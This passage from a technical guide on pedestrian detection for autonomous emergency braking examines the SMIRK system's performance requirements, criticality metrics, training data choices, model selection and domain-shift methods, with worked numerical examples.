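Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, measured how many critical cases this assumption misses. In simulated traffic, time to collision flagged only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical, though 99% of those it flagged were critical. The researchers' method flagged 45%, and 96% of its flags were correct. It calculates where a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk, in almost any direction,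 and checks whether the car could be there too. It also flags anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers also used the pedestrian's reachable area to create the labels. Many of the other 97% of pedestrians could have walked into the car's path but were not on course to do so, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that time to collision misses 97% of people who are about to be hit. An emergency brake that reacted to all of them would brake constantly. It is better to use the wider definition to decide which pedestrians the system must be able to detect, and a stricter rule to decide when to brake.

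### Six performance requirements, checked against each other

SMIRK's performance requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road, once the radar reports less than four seconds to collision.

| Quantity | Range | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 80 m | At least 93% |
| Missed pedestrians | 50 m | At most 7% |
| False positives per image | 80 m | At most 0.1% |
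| Misses in five consecutive images | 80 m | In 99% of sequences, no pedestrian missed in more than one image |
| Error in position | 80 m | At most 50 cm |
| Processing speed | Any | At least 10 images a second |

The 7% limit on misses and the 99% limit on sequences are hard to reconcile. If the detector misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of two or more misses in five images is

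1 − (1 − p)^5 − 5p(1 − p)^4.

For p = 0.07 this is 1 − 0.696 − 0.262, or about 4.2%. The sequence requirement allows 1%, so a detector that only just met the limit on misses would have about four times the allowed failure rate. To pass, it would have to miss no more than about 3.3% of images. Borg and colleagues' results tables list the sequence limit as 3% instead of 1%, and the complete component's 2.3% meets only the 3% limit.

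However, neighbouring video frames are not independent. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat once, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's component missed about 1.9% of images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.34% of sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share was nearly seven times as high. One likely cause is the safety cage's rule that an object rejected once stays rejected, so a single false rejection leads to a run of misses.

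The effect of a given miss rate on the road therefore depends on how the misses are distributed. A car approaching a person for four seconds takes 40 images. If a 7% miss rate is spread evenly, the detector misses the person in about three of them, and each miss lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 1.9 metres. If the misses are fully clustered, the detector misses seven people in a hundred for the whole approach and detects the others in every image. Even the sequence requirement would allow it to miss one person in a hundred for the whole approach. A limit per encounter would address the hazard more directly. It could require, for instance, that in 999 of 1,000 encounters the component reports the person while the car can still stop.

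*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers*, a 2025 study of attacks on laser sensors, gives some idea of how many consecutive misses a car can tolerate. In highway driving, losing track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, or four images at SMIRK's rate, delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. This was partly because the controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared. A different controller might tolerate longer losses, so each team needs to find this limit for its own car.

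The "one miss in five" rule comes from Gauerhof and colleagues, whose camera takes 30 images a second. They justify it by noting that the next component in their car ignores changes that last for only one image. Five of their images span a sixth of a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 3 metres. For SMIRK, five images span half a second, in which the car travels almost 10 metres. The same rule is therefore three times as lenient in time for SMIRK and needs a new justification.

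### Exposure and the choice of denominator

A limit of 0.1% false positives per image allows 36 an hour if the detector runs continuously at 10 images a second. SMIRK's detector runs only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds away. If that happens once an hour and lasts for 40 images, the limit allows one false positive in 25 hours. The requirement doesn't include how often the radar will report such an object, so it isn't enough to work out how often the car will brake unnecessarily.

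Clustering has the opposite effect on false positives, reducing the share of approaches they affect. A single false positive can make SMIRK brake at full power, because it can start braking after one accepted image. If each image had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 4% of 40-image approaches would contain at least one. If the network instead mistook one object in a thousand for a person throughout the approach, only 0.1% of approaches would contain false positives.

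The mix of test images matters even more. Borg and colleagues count false positives per image because an ordinary false-positive rate has no usable denominator when each image contains countless places where the detector correctly finds nothing. But only about 3% of their test images show no pedestrian. If all the permitted false positives fell on those images, the detector could mistake a cone for a person in one of every 30 cone images and still pass. It would then perform poorly on a road where most radar detections are not people.

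The accuracy requirement has a similar flaw. Borg and colleagues test it by dividing correct detections by all images within range, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would fail if more than 7% of the images showed only cones. A requirement should state the denominator and the mix of cases along with the percentage, or set separate limits for images with and without people.

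### Which errors deserve more weight

SMIRK's distance limits weight errors crudely, since an error at 79 metres counts fully and one at 81 metres not at all. Researchers have proposed finer measures. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats a missed object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safe distance, and accounts for the kind of collision that could follow. *EPSM* (2025) combines a score for objects with one for lanes, because errors in the two tasks can interact.

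Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as a physical cost. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while it was missing. If the object is stationary at distance R, the car's speed is v and its reaction time is t, the braking needed is

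a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

The table shows the formula's results for SMIRK at 70 km/h, assuming the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a pedestrian standing in the road. Kaul and colleagues cap the result at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of emergency braking.

| Distance when the detector first sees the person | Images missed since 80 m | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | about 15 | 4.3 m/s² |
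| 30 m | about 26 | 7.8 m/s² |
| 25 m | about 28 | 9.9 m/s² |

A plain miss rate weights all 28 misses equally, even though the first 15 add less than 2 m/s² to the braking needed and the next 13 use up nearly all of the car's available braking.

The severity of a false positive is the speed the car would lose unnecessarily, calculated as the average braking multiplied by the duration. In one recorded drive, a tracking system reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking needed was mild, never exceeding 1.6 m/s², but the car would have lost 26 km/h in total. Across two public data sets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose. Other thresholds would give other shares, but most of the errors counted in an ordinary accuracy score evidently had little effect on braking or steering.

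These values come from recordings, which can make a miss look less dangerous than it is. In another drive, the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 16 seconds, but the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because the recorded car was slowing down during that time. A car that depended on the detector might have kept its speed and needed far harder braking. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding serious errors in large data sets, but say they cannot replace closed-loop tests, in which the car reacts to what its detector reports. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) scores how well predicted boxes cover the real objects and checks that score against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation.

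A team can use such weights to decide which errors to fix first, but it should also keep the unweighted counts, because each weight depends on a model of what people will do next, and that model can be wrong. For example, a child standing at the roadside may get a low weight until she runs into the road.

### Robustness and review

SMIRK has four robustness requirements for pedestrians within 50 metres. The component must perform as required in every situation within the operating domain, and it must identify people in any upright pose, of any size and of any appearance. People sitting or lying in the road do not count as upright.

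None of the four has its own numerical limit, so testers have to apply the performance limits to each group separately. Children make up one in eight pedestrian images in SMIRK's data. A detector that missed 15% of them and 5% of adults would miss 6.25% overall and meet the 7% limit, even though it missed children three times as often as adults. To find the groups and conditions that need checking, Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing how inputs can vary: within the domain, through outside influences such as weather, and through known equipment faults. Gauerhof and colleagues have a separate requirement for equipment faults such as scratched lenses. SMIRK has no such robustness requirement, although its data requirements call for examples of system failures.

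Borg and colleagues reviewed the specification in a Fagan inspection, a formal procedure in which reviewers first read the document alone, each from an assigned perspective, and then compare their findings at a meeting. The lead authors then correct the document, and the reviewers check the corrections. This inspection produced the requirements on size and appearance. The team also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. In the simplest version, if one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same problems, which is a real risk when they work on the same project.

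AMLAS also suggests simulating a component that meets the requirements and observing the results. For SMIRK, a developer could replace the detector with a script that is given the pedestrian's true position but fails to report it in 7% of images, first at random and then in long runs of consecutive images. If the car hits pedestrians in the second case, the requirement is too weak, and the team learns this before training a model.

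The review should also establish who can measure each quantity once the car is on the road. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for this, based on a project with four prototype vehicles. In its example, safety engineers want to monitor the probability of missing a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but a car can't measure this directly because it has no record of the pedestrians it failed to detect. The experts who built the detector then propose substitutes, such as the network's estimated uncertainty or the weather, time of day and speed. The team records each choice and the safety requirement behind it, so that the architects can provide the necessary sensors and software interfaces early in the design.

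## Choosing data and training to reduce generalisation error

Once a team has its requirements, it can collect data and train the network. This work widens the safety margin. If the car can tolerate errors on 5% of images and better training lowers the detector's error rate from 2.5% to 1.5%, the margin grows from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

A team cannot calculate a safety margin for a detector as an engineer can for a bridge, because the detector's error rate in use depends on images the team has never seen. For example, SMIRK's developers set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 because it then produced 0.1 false positives per 100 validation images, the limit in the requirements. At the same threshold, Borg and colleagues measured 0.42 false positives per 100 images on the internal test data within 80 metres. The validation images showed the same three people and the same cylinder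 as the training images, whereas the internal test data contained new people, cones and spheres.

Ordinary training also does little to reduce errors on rare cases. Suppose one street scene in 5,000 includes a wheelchair user. A training set of 10,000 images would contain about two such scenes, and missing both would add only 0.02 percentage points to the average error. Varshney suggests that the maximum error matters more than the average for a diagnostic model used on a handful of patients, and the same is true for the wheelchair user.

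### Requirements for the data

AMLAS asks developers to write requirements for four qualities of the data. SMIRK's requirements show what these look like in practice.

| Quality | Question | Examples from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the operating domain? | Every image shows a road from the position of the car's camera |
| Completeness | Do they cover the variations within it? | Pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, from standing still to running at 15 km/h, some partly hidden |
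| Balance | Are the shares of each group suitable? | Fair representation by gender and age; images with and without pedestrians |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension |

The relevance of data also depends on the equipment that produced it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers of a diagnostic model for British hospitals should use X-rays from the types of machine found there, because other machines may leave different traces in the image. If a team has to use data from a similar but not identical source, such as a prototype car, it should record why the difference doesn't matter.

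Collecting data for every combination of relevant factors soon becomes impractical. For a classifier of 43 road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, so even ten images of each would mean collecting 168,560. They recommend searching systematically for combinations with no data and recording why each gap is acceptable.

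A team that wants balanced training data must choose which population the data should match. People under 20 make up 23% of Sweden's population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those killed. SMIRK's developers chose to make their data resemble the fatal accidents, so one of their eight simulated figures is a child. They included a larger share of women than in fatal accidents to reduce possible gender bias. Equal numbers per class are not enough if the data underrepresents some of the people the model will be used on. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use on both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

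Label errors affect both training and measurement. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the labels first came from a majority vote of three specialists. When the same specialists instead agreed on labels through discussion, the same model's error rate fell by 30%. A simulator avoids such disagreements but can still produce misleading labels. In one SMIRK image, what was probably a single visible pixel below a pedestrian's arm made the "correct" box much larger.

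### Keeping the data sets apart

Besides setting aside internal test and verification data, developers usually split the development data into a training set, which they use to adjust the network's parameters, and a validation set, which they use to make choices such as the confidence threshold. Leakage occurs when information from a test set influences development, and it makes the test score misleadingly good.

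Randomly splitting video frames can leak test data into training, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of frames to training, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of test frames will have both neighbours outside the training set. The other 96% will have an almost identical neighbour in it. SMIRK's developers therefore kept all frames from each video sequence in the same set. Augmented copies, such as rotated images, must also stay in the same set as their originals. For medical images, it is safer to split by patient, and sometimes by hospital.

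The team can also leak information from the internal test set without copying any images. If internal tests show that the detector often fails in bright sunlight, a sensible developer collects more sunny images and retrains. After several such rounds, the team has fitted its decisions to the internal test set, even though the algorithm never trained on it. This is why AMLAS hides the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the detector's errors on those particular images without correcting the general weakness.

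### SMIRK's simulated data

SMIRK's developers generated all their images with scripts. They took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran 616 scenarios with each, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of each figure's scenarios, it crossed the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. In the other 56, it moved along the road towards or away from the stationary car. Five basic shapes (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) also crossed the road in 20 scenarios each.

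The developers assigned whole figures to different data sets, because images of the same figure look so similar:

- **Development:** a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, a businessman and the cylinder.
- **Internal test:** a woman in casual clothes, a man in business-casual clothes, the sphere and the cone.
- **Verification:** a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

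This makes the verification test more demanding, since the detector was not trained on those figures. It also means that the network learned to recognise pedestrians from three adult figures. The data as a whole meets SMIRK's requirement to include every type of pedestrian, but the development set does not, because it contains no children. The detector still found over 99% of the children within 80 metres, which is good evidence that it can generalise between figures in this simulator. This is weaker evidence about real children, who vary far more than one computer model of a boy.

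The negative examples, images of things that are not pedestrians, were even weaker. Real footage contains bins, signs, bushes and dogs without anyone planning for them, whereas in the simulator only the clouds change unless a script adds something. About 1.75% of the development images were empty and 0.23% showed the cylinder. Borg and colleagues found the cylinder images essential for teaching the network to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes.

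The cylinder was not enough to represent other objects. On the internal test data, the detector reported a pedestrian in about 430 of the roughly 4,100 images within 80 metres that contained no person, or about one in ten. This suggests that it had partly learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the one the developers intended. Almost any object on the road in SMIRK's training images was a person, so detecting an object was nearly as useful as detecting a person. SMIRK therefore depended on its anomaly detector to reject objects that weren't people.

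Borg and colleagues regard how to specify negative examples for simulated data as an open question. A reasonable start would be to list the objects the radar is likely to report in the operating domain, simulate several versions of each, and keep some kinds of object out of training to test whether the detector has learned the general distinction.

### Choosing which images to label

Real cars can record far more images than people can label. Active learning uses the current network to choose among them:

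1. Run the detector on unlabelled recordings.
2. Score each image by how much its label is likely to teach the network.
3. Have people label the highest-scoring images, with a limit on the number from any one video.
4. Add them to the training set, retrain and measure the errors on an unchanged test set.
5. Repeat until errors in the important conditions stop falling or the budget runs out.

A common score is the uncertainty of the network's output. If p is the stated probability that an image contains a pedestrian, its entropy is

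H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An image with an output of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and one with an output of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the person labelling would see the first image sooner. Another option is to train several networks and choose images on which they disagree. Mohseni and colleagues also describe ViewAL, which identifies inconsistent predictions across different viewpoints of the same scene.

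Active learning can bring a large gain when important cases are rare. Suppose half-hidden pedestrians appear in one recorded image in 1,000 and the team has the budget to label 5,000 images. A random selection would include about five images of these pedestrians. If 10% of the images chosen by active learning showed them, the team would get 500.

Uncertainty scores don't reveal the detector's confident mistakes, though. If the detector is confident that a man in a reflective jacket is not a person, his image gets a low score and nobody labels it. A team should therefore also label some random images, and some where another sensor or a later frame suggests the detector was wrong. For example, if the detector finds a person in frames 1 to 4 and 6 to 9, the team should check frame 5 even if its uncertainty score is low. The selected images also contain too many difficult cases to represent normal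 driving, so the team needs a separately drawn test set to estimate the error rate.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

Developers can also make better use of images they have already labelled by giving difficult ones more weight in the loss. Suppose a batch contains 98 easy images with a loss of 0.05 each and two images of half-hidden pedestrians with a loss of 1.5 each. The two hard images contribute 3.0 of the total loss of 7.9, or 38%. If the developer multiplies their weight by five, they contribute 75%, so training puts much more emphasis on reducing their loss.

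Mohseni and colleagues describe several ways to find hard images, including measuring each image's distance from the boundary between classes and estimating how strongly it would change the network's parameters. Putting too much weight on hard images can increase errors on ordinary ones, so the team has to check both.

Hard-example weighting gives more weight to images with a high loss, but mislabelled images also have a high loss. If someone labelled a pedestrian as background, a good network will still predict a pedestrian, and the weighting will push it towards the wrong label. One method of learning from noisy labels does the opposite and trains only on images with small losses. This excludes many wrong labels but may also exclude correctly labelled images that are hard to classify, such as those of half-hidden children. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these images from mislabelled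 ones.

Reviewers should inspect the high-loss images first. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 wrong labels and 100 correctly labelled hard cases, reviewing the 200 or 300 with the highest losses would probably find most of both. The reviewers can then correct the wrong labels and give extra weight to the hard cases. They should also review a random sample, because a large network may memorise some wrong labels and give them a low loss. Correcting labels can be worthwhile even in well-known data sets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where many pictures show several objects but have only one label. Mohseni and colleagues report that training on corrected labels improved accuracy and robustness.

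### Regularisation and model capacity

Regularisation often works by adding a penalty for complexity to the average training loss, R_emp(h), so that the network has less reason to fit accidental details. The training algorithm then minimises

R_emp(h) + λΩ(h),

where Ω(h) measures the complexity of the model and λ sets how much complexity costs. Suppose a detector errs on 0.5% of training images and 2.5% of held-out images. A suitable penalty might change these rates to 1% and 2%. The detector fits the training set less well but does better on new images. If λ is too large, both rates rise because the network can no longer learn real differences.

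Early stopping, in which the developer ends training when the validation error stops improving, has a similar effect. Another kind of regularisation penalises the network when a slight change to the image changes its output.

A wider or deeper network can also reduce error if the small one cannot represent the differences between people and other objects. Mohseni and colleagues cite evidence that, with enough training data, wider and deeper networks consistently cope better with distribution shifts. If training and held-out error are both high, a larger network may help. If only the held-out error is high, more varied data or stronger regularisation is better to try first.

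A larger network also takes longer to run. SMIRK's developers chose a small version of YOLO for its balance of speed and accuracy. It took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image in system tests, and the requirement allowed 100, so they could have used a somewhat larger network. But the development data included only three pedestrians, so more varied data would probably have helped more than a larger network.

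### Augmentation and AugMix

If a chest X-ray classifier must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees, developers can augment the training data by rotating each image in one-degree steps in both directions, which gives 30 extra copies. These copies train the network to ignore rotation, but they don't add the variety that images from 30 more patients would. Any marked regions must rotate with the image. The label must also remain correct after the alteration. For example, erasing random patches can prepare a detector for partly hidden pedestrians, but erasing a whole pedestrian while keeping the label trains it to report pedestrians where there are none.

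AugMix, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues for image classification, combines augmentation with a penalty for inconsistent outputs. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Make several altered versions, each with a short random sequence of operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colours.
2. Blend these versions with random weights, then blend the result with the original so that the object stays recognisable.
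3. Repeat the process to get a second mixture.
4. Run the network on the original and both mixtures. Call its output probabilities p, q₁ and q₂.
5. Calculate their average, m = (p + q₁ + q₂)/3.
6. Measure how far the three outputs are from that average:

JS = [KL(p‖m) + KL(q₁‖m) + KL(q₂‖m)]/3, where KL(a‖b) = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ).

7. Add this disagreement, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual loss on the original image:

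loss = −ln p(correct label) + λ JS.

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.8 for one mixture and 0.4 for the other. The average is 0.7. The three KL terms are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and their mean, JS, is about 0.111. The usual loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. With λ = 12, the total is 0.105 + 1.336 = 1.44, mostly from the disagreement between the outputs. If all three outputs were 0.9, the total would be 0.105.

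Outputs can agree and still be wrong. If all three were 0.1, only the usual loss, now 2.30, would penalise them. If all three were 0.5, the total loss would be 0.69, less than half that in the example, even though the network would now be undecided about an image it had classified correctly. Developers should therefore check that a large λ has not made the network worse on ordinary images. In a detector's training images, rotating or shifting the image moves the pedestrian's box, so developers need to either change only colour and texture or match the boxes before comparing outputs.

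### Pretrained vision models under natural corruption

Early research on corrupted images relied heavily on ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that adds synthetic noise, blur, snow and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Tests on ImageNet-C showed that simple changes could cause unexpected errors, and the AugMix method was evaluated on it. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest for driving, because it tests whether a model can classify a picture, not whether it can locate a pedestrian. Driving researchers use benchmarks such as KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which apply corruptions to recordings from cars.

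Developers also increasingly start from large pretrained models. In pretraining, a network learns general visual features from a very large collection of images, often without human labels. Developers then train it further on their own task, or keep it frozen and train a smaller network on its outputs. The collections have grown quickly. *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) reports that the vision model DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, and *S2Planner* (2026) reports that its successor, DINOv3, learned from 1.7 billion. SMIRK's detector, by contrast, started without pretrained weights.

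*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) applies this approach to detection with a camera and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The system, RoboDistill, starts from SAM, a model that outlines objects and was trained on more than a billion outlines. The researchers adapted SAM to driving scenes by pretraining it further, refined its image features at several scales and combined them with the LiDAR features. On the KITTI-C and nuScenes-C benchmarks, RoboDistill performed better than or competitively with other methods under most of the complex corruptions.

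This is encouraging, but "most" allows for exceptions, and a team needs to know whether its operating domain includes them. The researchers also say that RoboDistill depends heavily on the quality of SAM's features, and they plan to test more realistic corruptions. For now, pretraining appears to reduce the damage from corruption, but teams still need to test each condition.

*The Constant Eye* (2026) suggests that pretraining may help networks handle changes in visual style. The researchers showed the same driving scene in different styles to a frozen DINOv3 network and to VoVNet, an image network used in an existing driving system. DINOv3's internal features kept the layout of the scene, while VoVNet's became fragmented and noisy. But stable features do not guarantee correct driving decisions, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining because the networks also differ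 in design.

Pretraining makes the data requirements harder to check. A team can inspect its own images for relevance, balance and correct labels, but it can't do this thoroughly for 1.7 billion images that someone else collected. The collection may include pictures from a public test set, so verification images that the team recorded itself and never published are especially valuable.

*Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs* describes training on real data from varied weather as the most effective approach to changes in weather, but one that becomes prohibitively expensive when each further task needs its own data. Augmentation is cheaper but requires developers to know which changes to imitate. Mohseni and colleagues cite work in which some of the best training methods for one kind of distribution shift worsened performance under another. Later sections cover preparation for new places and sensors,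 and adversarial training against deliberate attacks.

### What more data and computing can achieve

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the self-driving company Waymo, measured the effect of scale on models that predict road users' movements and plan the car's path. The researchers used about 500,000 hours of driving data and varied model size, the amount of data and compute. Performance improved as a power law of training compute. As the compute budget grew, the optimal model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the optimal data set size.

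If computing is proportional to model size times data, and the growth exponent for model size is 1.5 times that for data, ten times the computing calls for a model about 4 times as large and 2.5 times as much data. A power law also means diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in computing cut a detector's error rate by 20%, for example, halving the error rate would take almost 1,300 times as much computing.

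The Waymo study covers forecasting and planning, so it doesn't establish that the same power law holds for detecting pedestrians in images. The law also describes overall performance, which can improve while a rare case stays dangerous. The choice of data matters as well as the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. This supports the idea behind active learning but doesn't show which selection method is best.

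### Choosing among trained models

Training usually produces many candidate networks. Developers often choose among them using a fitness function, which combines several measures into a single score. The default function in the version of YOLO used in SMIRK is based on average precision, which combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of pedestrians found) over all confidence thresholds. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the labelled box.

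The default function gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an overlap of 0.5 and 90% to its mean over ten overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose candidate A scores 0.99 on the first measure and 0.70 on the second, while candidate B scores 0.96 and 0.75. The default scores are 0.729 for A and 0.771 for B, so the function selects B, whose boxes are tighter. A may be safer for an emergency brake because it detects people more reliably, even if its boxes fit them less exactly. SMIRK's developers used only the measure at an overlap of 0.5, which would select A. They could have added terms for gender, size or other groups, but they preferred a simple score that people could understand.

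Even their simpler score, average precision, can hide a safety trade-off. On the internal test data, adding the anomaly detector raised average precision from 0.9942 to 0.995. False detections fell from 711 to 20, but missed pedestrians rose from 191 to 212. A developer who looked only at the score might not notice the 21 additional misses. The change may still be right for SMIRK, because unnecessary braking is dangerous, but whoever makes that decision should know about the additional misses.

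Averages over all pedestrians can also hide poor detection at the edge of the image. The detector alone found 99.9% of pedestrians in the internal test data but only 78% of those at the edge, who were entering or leaving the camera's view and may be about to step in front of the car. These images made up 0.6% of the data but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. Suppose retraining removed 300 false detections but caused 200 more misses at the edge. Total errors would fall from 902 to 802, but the detector would find only 53% of the pedestrians at the edge.

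Hawkins and colleagues treat model selection as a problem with several objectives. Developers can discard a model if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Choosing among the remaining models involves trade-offs, and the best choice may differ between a rural road and a city. A sensible procedure is to set minimum results for each important group and hazard, reject models that fail any of them, and use an average score only to rank the rest. The team should agree on those minimums before it sees the results and record the reasons for its final choice in the model development log.

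## Preparing for and adapting to a change of domain

A car's detector that meets its requirements on the test data may still fail when the car enters another city, gets a new camera or drives in snow for the first time. A team can prepare the detector for such a change during training, adapt it once they have data from the new conditions, or let it adapt itself while the car is driving. The choice depends on what has changed and which data the team can get.

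### Covariate shift and label shift

Let p_S(x, y) be the distribution of images x and correct labels y in the training data (the source domain), and p_T(x, y) their distribution in use (the target domain). In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not, so p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x) while p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). For example, fog changes how a person looks in an image, but the correct label is still "person". In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before, so p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y) while p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y).

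If the team knows how the mix of images has changed, it can weight each training image by p_T(x)/p_S(x). In the winter-driving example from the first section, rainy nights make up 10% of the test set and 40% of winter driving, while fine days make up 40% and 15%. If the training set has the same mix as the test set, each image of a rainy night gets a weight of 4 and each image of a fine day gets about 0.38. Weighting can't help with snow if the training set has no images of it.

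For label shift, the team can correct the model's output without retraining. Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays from the summer and used in winter. Consider the reverse case, with invented rates: 10% of patients in the training data had pneumonia, but only 2% of current patients do. For one X-ray, the model gives a probability of 50%. The corrected probability is

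p_T(y|x) = p_S(y|x) w(y) / Σ p_S(y′|x) w(y′), where w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y) and the sum runs over all classes y′.

The weights are 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09 for no pneumonia. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.10 and 0.544, so the corrected probability of pneumonia is 0.10/0.644, or about 16%. A doctor who treats patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 30% would treat this patient only if the probability were left uncorrected.

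The hospital can estimate the new rate of pneumonia without labels. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 5% of those who don't. If the new rate is π, the model flags a share of 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) of all patients. If it now flags 6.5% of patients, π is 2%. This estimate is unreliable if the hospital has also changed its scanner, because the 80% and 5% may no longer hold.

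Label shift also affects classifiers in cars. About 98% of SMIRK's development images showed a pedestrian. A well-calibrated classifier trained on that mix would assign a 98% probability of "pedestrian" to an image with no evidence either way. On a road where only half the objects reported by the radar are people, the corrected probability is 50%.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists two further kinds of shift. In conditional shift, the appearance of a class changes, as when the "car" class was mostly sedans in training but is mostly trucks in use. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, road-surface features that indicated safety in the dry may indicate danger in the wet. The team needs some labels to detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of images stays the same.

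### Matching the method to the data

| Data from the new domain | Approach | When the network changes | What the team can test before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Domain generalisation | During training | The final network, on other domains kept out of training |
| Unlabelled images | Domain adaptation | Before release | The final network, on a small labelled sample from the new domain |
| Only the live stream | Test-time adaptation | During use | The first version and the updating procedure |

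A team that can label a large number of images from the new domain can train on them. If it adapts the model using unlabelled images instead, it should still label a few hundred for testing, because otherwise it can't tell whether the adaptation worked.

### Domain generalisation

Developers can prepare for an unknown domain through domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's textures, light and weather at random. They aim to make the variation wide enough that real streets fall within it. They can also restyle simulated images with the colours and textures of real photographs.

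Other methods change what the network learns from the same images. Mohseni and colleagues describe one called Representation Self-Challenging, in which the training algorithm repeatedly finds the internal features that contribute most to the correct answer, removes them, and trains the network to answer correctly with the rest. A detector that relied mainly on the texture of clothing would also have to learn the shape of a head and shoulders, which is less likely to change with the weather.

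Developers can also train on several source domains, which lets them measure generalisation. A team with recordings from five cities can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until it has held out each city once. If the error rates are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.1%, 3.4% and 6.2%, the mean is 3.7%, but it comes from only five changes of city, however many images the team has. The next city could easily be as difficult as the worst of these five.

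### Domain-adversarial training

If the team has unlabelled images from the new domain, it can train the network to use features that are the same in both domains. Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, divides the network into three parts. A feature extractor with parameters θ_f turns the image into internal features. From these, a label predictor (θ_y) finds the class, and a domain classifier (θ_d) guesses whether the image came from the source or the target. The objective is

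L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d),

where L_y is the loss on the source labels, L_d is the domain classifier's loss and λ sets how much the domains matter. Training minimises this over θ_f and θ_y and maximises it over θ_d. The domain classifier therefore gets better at telling the domains apart, while the feature extractor removes the differences it uses. Gradient reversal makes both happen in one pass:

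1. Run labelled source images and unlabelled target images through the feature extractor.
2. Calculate L_y on the source images and L_d on all of them.
3. Update the label predictor to reduce L_y and the domain classifier to reduce L_d.
4. Send both gradients back to the feature extractor, but first multiply the gradient of L_d by −λ.

With step size η, the feature extractor's update is

θ_f ← θ_f − η(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f).

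Suppose that, for one parameter, the gradient of the label loss is 0.2 and the gradient of the domain loss is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the step still reduces the label loss. With λ = 1, it is −0.3, so the step makes the domains more alike but increases the label loss. Developers therefore often start with λ near zero and raise it gradually.

Aligning the feature distributions of the two domains can cause many errors on the target if the classes have also changed in frequency. Suppose half of the source images show a pedestrian but only 10% of the target images do. If training makes the features identically distributed in both domains, the network must predict pedestrians equally often in both. A network that classifies every source image correctly would then predict a pedestrian in 50% of the target images, and at least 40% of its predictions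 on them would be wrong. Before using this method, a team should check for label shift and, if necessary, resample the source images to match the target's class frequencies.

### Self-training with pseudo-labels

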